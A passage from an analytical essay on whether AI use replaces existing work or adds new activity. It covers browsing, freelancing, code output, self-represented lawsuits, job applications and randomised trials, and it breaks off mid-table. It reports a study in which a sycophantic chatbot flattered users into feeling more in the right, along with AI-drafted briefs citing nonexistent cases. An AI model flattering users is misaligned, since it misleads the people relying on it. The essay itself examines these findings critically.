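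The leisure estimate is imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, leisure browsing could have risen to anywhere between 1.1 and 18 times its previous level. The change in productive browsing could have been anywhere between a fall of nearly two-thirds and a near tripling, so "unchanged" means only that the study detected no change. For low-income households alone, the same method gives an estimate of 93 times the previous level of leisure browsing, which is not believable.

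Past habits could also predict later leisure for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. A twelve-year-old who used Quizlet in 2021 was fifteen in 2024, and may have played more games whether or not the family used chatbots. In the study's favour, more and less exposed households followed similar trends in 2022, and the gap opened mainly in 2024, as ChatGPT use grew. But the method divides by a small difference in adoption, so small errors can change the estimate a lot. If other causes explained half of the extra 4% in leisure browsing, the multiple would drop from 4.5 to about 2.1.

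If productive browsing took as long as before, ChatGPT freed no browsing time, so the extra leisure time must have come from somewhere else. The data exclude phones, television and everything people do offline, so a family that switched from streaming films on a tablet to streaming them on a laptop would appear to have more leisure. ChatGPT may also have shortened chores away from the computer, such as phoning a company about a bill, but browsing records can't show whether it did, or whether a household stopped paying an accountant.

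The records do support the more modest conclusion that people mostly use ChatGPT at home while doing their own tasks, often with a search engine open as well.

### Freelancers

Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr are the clearest test of whether AI replaces paid experts, because every job on them is a task someone was willing to pay for. Surveys of firms' headcount leave these jobs out.

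*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) reviews several studies of these marketplaces. In one, demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, held steady or rose. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found large falls in job posts for writing, coding and image creation. A general slump in freelancing would have affected all kinds of work, so the uneven fall is good evidence that AI replaced some paid labour, but it doesn't show who does the work now. A café owner who used to pay for menu translations may now do them with a chatbot, or may have a waiter do them with one.

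Stevens looked at spending instead, using records from Ramp, an expense management company where Stevens works. The sample was firms that bought freelance work through marketplaces in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. The firms that had relied most on freelancers made the largest cuts in that spending and the largest increases in AI spending.

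The way Stevens chose the firms exaggerates the fall. A firm that hired a designer in early 2022 to build its website probably didn't need another website in 2025, and a firm that first hired a freelancer in 2024 isn't in the sample. These firms' spending would probably have dropped even without AI. The heaviest users of freelancers also spent more on them in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending may have started falling before ChatGPT existed.

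For each dollar that the heaviest users cut from freelance spending, they spent $0.03 more on AI, and the next group spent $0.30 more. Stevens describes the first result as a 20- to 25-fold saving, although $0.03 on the dollar would be 33-fold. Neither estimate includes the time of whoever now does the job. Suppose a firm used to pay a freelancer $1,000 for a brochure, and an employee who earns $40 an hour now makes it in eight hours with $30 worth of AI. The AI costs 3% of the freelancer's fee, but with $320 in wages the brochure costs $350, or about a third of the fee.

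The same figures suggest that replacing freelancers accounts for very little of what firms spend on AI. Freelance marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell by 0.52 percentage points. Even if firms spent $0.30 on AI for each dollar they cut, replacing all of that work would take about 0.16 points of their spending, or roughly 5% of what they spend on AI. The other 95% must have gone to other uses, such as helping employees with their own work or adding AI features to products. AI may well have taken a large part of the marketplaces' business, but even before ChatGPT these firms spent only 66 cents of every $100 there.

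### Why the losses can't be added up

The percentages for searches, websites, forums and freelancers look comparable, but they describe different groups.

| What shrank | Fall | Whose activity it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches (Padilla and colleagues) | 22% | People who had taken up a chatbot about five months earlier |
| Web searches (Shi and colleagues) | 39% | Households that had taken up ChatGPT five to seven months earlier |
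| Search visits to English Wikipedia (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan) | 5% | All readers, including those without AI Overviews |
| Answers on Stack Overflow (*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions*) | 22% | Everyone who answers there, with no comparison group |
| Freelance share of spending (Stevens) | 79% | Firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022 |

By the end of 2024, about 16% of the households in Blank and colleagues' data had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer. If those households had previously searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by 22% to 39%, searches across all households would fall by only about 4% to 6%.

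Adding the losses together would also count some tasks more than once. A programmer who asks ChatGPT about an error message may skip a web search, a visit to Stack Overflow and a post there, so one task lowers three totals. Questions that the programmer would never have asked without AI don't affect these totals.

Counting each task once would still give small and large tasks equal weight. Suppose 1,000 chatbot users each make seven fewer searches a week, and each search would have taken a minute. They save about 117 hours of their own time. If ten of them also each drop a twelve-hour freelance job that week, freelancers lose 120 hours of paid work. Paid work would then make up only ten of the 7,010 tasks that AI replaced, but about half of the hours.

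## What grew: software, court filings and applications

If AI only took over work that people were already doing, the total amount of that work would stay the same, whereas new activity would add to it. Suppose a court receives 100 lawsuits a year, 11 of them from people without a lawyer. If six people who would have hired a lawyer use a chatbot instead, the court still receives 100 suits, and the share from people without a lawyer rises to 17%. If those six still hire lawyers and seven more people sue without one, the share also rises to about 17%, but the court receives 107 suits.

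Other causes can also raise a total, and the extra output may not be worth much. By the rule of a half, new tasks may bring users only about half of the apparent time saving. Much of what people produce with AI also goes to somebody else, such as a code reviewer, a judge or a recruiter, who has to spend time on it that the user doesn't pay for.

### More code than software

Software output is easier to check than workers' own reports of new tasks, but the result depends heavily on what you count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of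 using all three kinds of tool they studied: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | What it counts | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text written | 17.3 |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Changes proposed for a colleague to review | 2.5 |
| Repositories | Projects the developer worked on | 1.5 |
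| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

In Demirer and colleagues' study, commits, the main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They attribute the gap to the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, with one human step that initially matters as much as the code, doubling the code without adding human effort raises final output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

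A release can contain one small fix or a year's work, so the 30% understates the gain if AI lets developers put more into each release. To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

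The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. Download counts also exclude software that firms build for their own staff, such as the dashboards that Anthropic's engineers said they would not have made without Claude.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026 active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The study links an increase of about 46% to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the study can't show how much of it AI caused.

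Most of this looks like new activity. The developers made more changes while working about one more day a month. If AI had only replaced their effort, they would have made the same changes in less time. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so they did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Some of the changes may have come from a backlog that the company would have cleared eventually.

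The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers don't undo a change if they miss the problem or choose to repair it, and they don't need to undo a harmless feature that no customer uses. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests in general, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

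Human review also didn't keep up with the volume of code. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so AI took over part of the expert reviewers' job after creating more work for them.

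The two studies are compatible. Demirer and colleagues found an even larger increase at the pull request stage than He and colleagues found at this company. The gains shrink at later stages, which He and colleagues didn't measure.

### Suing without a lawyer

People without lawyers filed about 11% of civil cases in American federal courts for roughly two decades. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year before AI to 41,490. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) counts 29,323 for 2026 as of May, a faster pace than in 2025 if the count covers the fiscal year that starts in October.

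Most of these cases don't seem to come from people who gave up their lawyers. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly flat. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a slightly different set of cases and found that those with lawyers fell slightly, from 31,654 to 30,637 a quarter, while suits by plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423. Even if the whole fall came from people switching to filing without a lawyer, it would explain only 45% of the rise. The true share is probably lower, because part of the fall began before ChatGPT. But switching could be more common than the totals suggest if other people hired lawyers for new cases at the same time.

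Shah and Levy also found that the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from about 4,650 to 3,900 a year. A plaintiff can decide not to sue, but a defendant has to respond, with or without a lawyer. If people were mainly using AI to avoid lawyers' fees, more defendants should be representing themselves too. The drop therefore also suggests that AI mostly brought in new cases, although many defendants are companies or public bodies that would keep their lawyers anyway.

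The rise in self-representation is concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where a large part of the work is writing the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Self-representation barely increased in complex fields such as patents, where a plaintiff needs much more than a well-written document. We would expect this pattern if AI had made complaints easier to write.

### How much of the rise AI explains

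Court records don't show who used AI, so both studies looked for signs of it in the complaints. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and underrepresents self-represented plaintiffs, so it shows that AI text is spreading but not how many of those plaintiffs used AI.

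Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs in two large categories of case, and scored their complaints on three features typical of AI text: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate. For the period after ChatGPT's release, that left 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on the courts' standard forms.

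These shares are too small to explain the whole rise. In Cohen-Sasson's data, about 35% of self-represented suits filed after ChatGPT's release are in excess of the earlier average. Some plaintiffs presumably used AI in ways that leave no trace, for example to find out whether they had a case before writing the complaint themselves. Others may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

No comparison group can show whether AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. Shah and Levy instead rely on the long stable period before 2023 and on how widespread the rise is. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest count of any year from 2005 to 2022. A local policy or a few people who sue constantly couldn't easily produce that pattern. AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase, but how large a part is uncertain.

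Vermont shows how AI can combine with other causes. According to The Decoder, self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the new ones asked the court to make the US immigration agency process a delayed green card or citizenship application. Guides on Reddit advised people to draft the complaint with Microsoft's Copilot, pay a lawyer on Fiverr $150 to check it, and file in Vermont because its court was supposedly fast. Vermont accounts for about 13% of that year's national rise above the long-run average.

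These suits were in effect complaints to a public agency about its delays. For some applicants, AI and a $150 review by a lawyer on Fiverr may have replaced a much more expensive lawyer. Others would have kept waiting without this help, so the Fiverr lawyer gained a client. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of plaintiffs fell by two to four percentage points in cases classed as Social Security or immigration, so not all disputes with public bodies followed the same pattern.

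### Who benefits from the extra suits

Some of the new plaintiffs got settlements. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, although settlements can be small. Outright wins remained below 1% of these cases. Judges dismissed about 63% of them, up from about 60%, so the extra cases don't appear to be much weaker than the old ones.

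Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the freely written complaints with signs of AI, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-like ones cited more law. This doesn't conflict with the earlier finding. Only about one in six complaints in the comparison showed signs of AI, so a gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point.

People who file complaints with signs of AI are more often first-time plaintiffs, which fits the idea that AI helps people who previously had no way to bring a case. But they aren't mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had the filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Together with the quarterly totals, these shares imply that suits with a waiver rose by about 30% and suits without one by about 70%.

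Courts and defendants have to deal with every case, whatever its merits. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries (motions, orders and other items in the court's record) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. This was partly because there were more cases and partly because entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases haven't started to take longer, but only Congress can add judgeships to handle the extra work.

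Court filings can be slow to check even when they are well written. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better arguments from people without lawyers. She has also seen a brief that seemed sensible but cited cases that don't exist. Defendants' lawyers have to check such citations too. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by the law firm Fisher Phillips, which found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. A worker who would never have hired a lawyer can therefore use AI in a way that creates paid work for the employer's lawyers.

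A simple calculation shows when extra volume does more good than harm. Suppose AI leads residents to send their council 100 complaints that they wouldn't have written without it. Each takes a resident ten minutes to write and a council officer half an hour to handle. If everyone's time is worth $30 an hour, the complaints take $500 of residents' time and $1,500 of officers' time. If each justified complaint is worth $100 to the resident and the rest are worth nothing, the residents as a group gain overall if more than five are justified. But the benefits exceed the combined value of the residents' and officers' time only if more than 20 are justified.

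### More applications for the same jobs

Job applications have increased too, but the rise began long before chatbots. British employers received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3, according to the Institute of Student Employers (ISE). The average then jumped to 140 and stayed there for two years. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) reports an average of 141 in 2026.

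The jump came soon after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that AI contributed. But the average then stopped rising while AI use kept growing. Perhaps AI was only a small part of the cause, or employers limited the number of applications, for example by closing vacancies early. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports that applications per hire rose by 14% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a flat average unless different employers answered each year.

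Tyler names AI as one of four causes. The others are a weaker job market, a habit of applying first and deciding later, and looser academic requirements, which let more people apply. Graduate vacancies fell by 8%, which alone would raise applications per vacancy by about 9% even if nobody applied for more jobs. This drop can't be the whole explanation, because 22% of employers received more applications for the same number of vacancies.

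Recruiters in the United States process roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios (2026). The earlier figure dates from almost two years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have caused all the changes in between.

None of these counts measures AI use. HRO Today describes a survey by the company Clutch in which 80% of 590 job seekers used AI, and 86%, presumably of those users, said it let them send more applications a week. They may be right, but a difficult job market could make people both apply more and use AI.

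The freelance site Freelancer.com offers a better test because it introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Cui, Dias and Ye, studied the tool's effects. Fortune (2026) reports that applicants' letters fitted the jobs better, and that a closer fit made an interview more likely. Once the tool was in wide use, though, employers no longer went by the letters.

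A tailored letter used to show that the applicant had made some effort. For *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured how long people on the same site spent on each application and how well the text fitted the job. In one example from before chatbots, the applicant spent 33 seconds on a generic message. AI can now produce a tailored one almost as fast, so the text is weaker evidence of the applicant's interest. Galdin told Hospitality Net that companies may have become worse at choosing the best worker (*AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable*).

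Extra job applications also differ from extra lawsuits because they don't add jobs. Suppose 100 graduates compete for ten jobs and each applies for five of them, so every employer receives 50 applications. If AI lets each graduate apply for all ten, every employer receives 100, but still only ten people get jobs. A graduate who sends more applications than the others gains an advantage, but it disappears once everyone does the same. The extra applications may still do some good if people find jobs that suit them better, or if AI helps someone who struggles with writing to apply at all. Otherwise they mostly take up recruiters' time.

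### A conference with twice the submissions

Researchers face the same problem with papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027, even though it now limits each author to five. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure to AI tools, which let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's list doesn't show how many authors used AI. Submissions to other conferences in the field have also grown quickly, rising by 50% in a year at SODA and by 66% at ITCS.

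Unlike an extra job application, an extra paper can add something of value without taking it from anyone else. A correct solution to an open problem is useful even if its author can't explain it. But someone has to find the good papers among the mediocre ones. The 2027 committee has 99 members, so 1,665 submissions is almost 17 papers per member, whereas 800 would be about eight.

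## Randomised trials and the choice of comparison

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who uses AI, so the results show what AI changed much more clearly than a fall in searches or a rise in lawsuits does. But the people who don't get AI have to do something else, and the researchers usually choose what. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that a chatbot has an effect only relative to what the person would otherwise have done, so a different alternative can turn a benefit into a harm.

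Tappin begins with a study in *Science* about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and flatter them. Participants discussed a real quarrel with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, and those who got the sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were in the right. But in one of the experiments, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified. The results therefore show the effect of using one kind of chatbot rather than another. Someone who would otherwise have complained to a spouse might have heard just as much flattery.

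An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison can change a trial's result. Suppose people take a ten-question quiz about their rights as tenants and average seven correct answers with a chatbot, five with no help, seven after searching the web and eight after talking to a housing adviser. The chatbot group would score two points higher than people with no help, the same as people who searched the web, and one point lower than people who talked to an adviser.

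The chatbot's effect on its actual users depends on how many of them would otherwise have asked the adviser, searched or guessed. If 20 out of 100 would have asked the adviser, 50 searched and 30 guessed, the chatbot adds 40 correct answers in total. If 60 would have asked the adviser, 30 searched and 10 guessed, users get 40 fewer correct answers than they would have without it.

Tappin describes two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which ChatGPT users ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, and about as well informed as people who searched the web. Compared with material from expert bodies such as the World Health Organization, chatbots sometimes did as well or better and sometimes did worse. Most of these studies used versions of ChatGPT that are now old.

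Sometimes the alternative is itself harmful. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, users' symptoms improved over four weeks relative to people on a waiting list. But knowing that you are waiting for treatment may make you feel worse, which would exaggerate Therabot's benefit. Press coverage suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapists, but the trial didn't compare them. Still, therapists are scarce, and a waiting list is a realistic comparison for patients who would otherwise wait months for treatment.

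The same question arises in law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI that leads people into a harmful decision "they would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any AI, with a different AI or with some other source of information.

### Researching political issues

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides the clearest comparison with people's own effort. The researchers recruited 1,147 UK residents online and asked how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model)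 or with a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two topics they hadn't researched showed how much their answers would have shifted anyway.

Doing research helped people tell true statements from false ones, and chatbot users and searchers improved by almost the same amount. The average gain was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and chatbot users gained 0.02 more than searchers. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on both topics combined, compared with 19.8 minutes for searchers. For someone who would otherwise have searched, the benefit of the chatbot was therefore about two minutes saved, worth roughly a dollar at $30 an hour.

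The finding that chatbot users and searchers gained almost the same amount is uncertain. The plausible range for the difference is −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbot users may have gained less than searchers, by up to about a third of the average gain, or more, by up to about half of it. Luettgau and colleagues treat the result as evidence of no difference because this range contains all the values they had defined as negligible. The usual test for equivalence instead requires the whole range to lie within the negligible values. A large difference is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

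The chatbots also couldn't search the web, though most now can. Many search engines now show AI summaries, so a new trial would have trouble finding one without AI. Voters who ask a chatbot also might not have used a search engine otherwise. They might have watched the news or not looked for information at all. In the team's survey after the 2024 election, 54% of adults had got political information from television in the past four weeks, and 29% from internet search.

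What people learn by searching may also last longer. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested a fact-checking system on 961 people. Participants either used a version that gave a verdict with evidence, used a version that guided them through the evidence without a verdict, searched for themselves, or read unrelated news. The two AI groups showed the largest immediate improvement. Ten days later, without the system, they judged new claims no better than the people who had read unrelated news, while those who had searched for themselves did much better.

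However, Churina and colleagues added the self-search group in a later phase, so its members weren't part of the original randomisation and may have differed from the other participants. If the result holds, a trial that tests people only on the same day would miss a downside of replacing their own effort with AI.

### Medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues chose a comparison close to real life. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant searching the web or relying on what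 they knew.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People using their usual methods had 1.76 times the odds of those using the models, which implies they named one at most about 48% of the time. All the groups did about equally badly at deciding what to do, with 43% of answers correct.

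Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users left out symptoms. Users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 of 30 sampled conversations. They then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions, since only about a third of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were relevant. The chatbot also gave different advice to two people who described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, telling one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

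In a press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the Oxford team called chatbots "less helpful than search engines". That overstates the result, because the comparison group could also use methods other than search engines, and the chatbot users were just as good at choosing where to seek help. The trial also had no group that spoke to a doctor, which is the relevant comparison for the roughly one user in seven who skips a visit because of AI.

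The three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, though perhaps not with real users. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. OpenAI launched a newer product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. That error rate is worrying, but the test had no human users and no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better without the product.

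### Patients who have already booked a doctor

Two other trials gave patients AI before an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial on the Google Health app, which the researchers offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used a specially designed assistant were more likely to feel prepared for their visit than people who used a plainer chatbot. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either one works better than writing down a few questions on paper.

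In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared patients who were offered a chatbot with patients who were not. At a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025, they randomly selected half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors and offered them a link to a chatbot that a start-up had built on a general-purpose language model. The sample covered 11,666 completed visits. Most patients came from rural areas and probably had little experience of AI, so few people in the comparison group are likely to have used another chatbot. It would be hard to find such a group for a similar trial in the United States.

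Offering patients the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients who got the offer used it. If the offer had no effect on the rest, using the chatbot reduced prescriptions by about 27 points among those who used it (4.6 divided by 0.17). The chatbot's advice was consistent with both changes. It attached warnings to most mentions of medicines and recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

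Patients offered the chatbot were as likely as the others to attend their appointments, so it didn't replace the doctor for people who had already booked. It may have affected whether people book, but the trial couldn't measure that. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, but some of the prescriptions that weren't written may have been necessary, so it is unclear whether patients were better off.

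### Chatbots and loneliness

Surveys can't show whether AI makes people lonely or lonely people turn to AI. In the best-known trial on the subject, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (free choice, personal or impersonal). Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it makes people more or less lonely than not using it.

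No group went without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less at the end of the month than at the start, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Random assignment does allow comparisons between the nine groups. For a given amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. These estimates aren't purely experimental, because they hold daily use fixed and the assigned group affected daily use. The expressive-voice group averaged 6.2 minutes a day and the text group 4.4. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore above average for the text group but about average for the expressive-voice group, and random assignment doesn't guarantee that two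 such people are otherwise alike.

The most alarming result, that heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a woman whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the move. The same caution applies to the link between sustained AI companionship and lower well-being in *Living with AI Companions* (2026).

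The table shows results from experiments that did compare chatbots with something else. Tappin describes some of these results, and the rest come from the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

| What the comparison group did | How much the chatbot reduced loneliness, relative to this |
|---|---|
| Sat with their thoughts | More |
| Watched YouTube | More |
| Wrote in a journal | More |
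| Talked to an anonymous stranger online | About as much |
| Texted every day with another person, chosen at random | Less |

The last result may exaggerate the advantage of human company, because the people who texted each other had first met briefly in person. Researchers sometimes pick a comparison because it resembles using a chatbot. For example, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the other group played word games every day for three weeks. None of these studies compared a chatbot with participants' own friends or family.

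### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can take AI away from people who already use it and let them replace it however they like, so the researchers don't have to choose the alternative themselves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 American ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

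The people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Their mood and general well-being didn't measurably change. They worked about as long as before, but people with fixed hours would do that even if they got less done.

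When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of respondents reported little or no change, and almost as many reported an improvement. In 7.7% of answers, people mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. More may have done so without mentioning it. Because the question was about social life, people had no reason to mention things they had looked up on the web instead or tasks they had dropped.

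This is good evidence that AI replaces some informal help even when people use it for practical tasks. It is also evidence that the correlation with heavy use is not causal, since people who had spent more time on AI each day gained no more from giving it up than lighter users did, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who value it most. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness between the two groups was larger, at 0.16, although usage records showed no significant difference in their ChatGPT use by then. Those who had given up AI may have kept up new social habits, but only 442 people answered that survey. Giving up AI for a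 fortnight also differs from never having had it. Tappin notes that once everyone uses chatbots, friends may be less available because they are talking to chatbots themselves.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Trials that take AI away get harder to run as people come to rely on it. METR, the nonprofit whose research found that programmers overestimated their gains from AI, had this problem in its second trial of experienced open-source developers. In both trials, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomised whether they could use AI for each task.

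In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4% for new recruits. Given sampling error, the true effect could be zero in either group. METR also considers the data unreliable because the tasks where AI helps most were often missing.

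Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take four hours by hand and 3.8 hours with AI, while the other two take twenty hours by hand and two hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the average time from 7.2 hours to 3.4, or by 52%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a cut of only 5%.

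Other gaps in the data probably bias the estimate in the same direction. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Others left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

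*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much this could matter by giving more weight to the kinds of task and developer for which AI seemed to help most. This raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to about 20%. The author chose weights that tend to give a high figure and doesn't offer the result as a best guess. Reweighting also can't replace the missing data on tasks that developers never submitted.

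METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers' productivity. That seems right for the time a task takes, but the hours missing from the figures may not all be real savings. A developer who avoids twenty-hour tasks in a trial may well avoid them in ordinary life too, and if a task isn't worth doing by hand, the gain from doing it with AI is smaller than the apparent time saving. The unfinished tasks in the trial suggest that some of this work wouldn't be done without AI.

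METR is considering several new designs, including shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign every developer the same task, so that nobody could withhold tasks that AI is good at. But developers without AI would then have to do work they might otherwise have skipped, so the trial would measure the apparent time saving.

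## What each pattern implies for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI's economic effects start from the time it appears to save, so they must make an assumption about who would have done the work otherwise. To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chatbot outside their jobs. Each would take the user 75 minutes unaided and takes 15 minutes with AI, so the apparent saving is one hour per task, or 100 hours.

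### A hundred tasks, split three ways

All the numbers in this example are invented. Everyone's time is worth $30 an hour, and the AI's results are as good as anyone else's. An expert would do the task in half an hour and charge $60, and the client would spend 15 minutes explaining it. People who hire the expert don't trust themselves to do the task alone. A friend and the user would spend half an hour on it together. If nobody would have done the task, the user's gain is $15 by the rule of a half.

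| | Mixed | Mostly experts | Mostly new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks an expert would have done | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| Tasks the user would have done alone | 50 | 20 | 15 |
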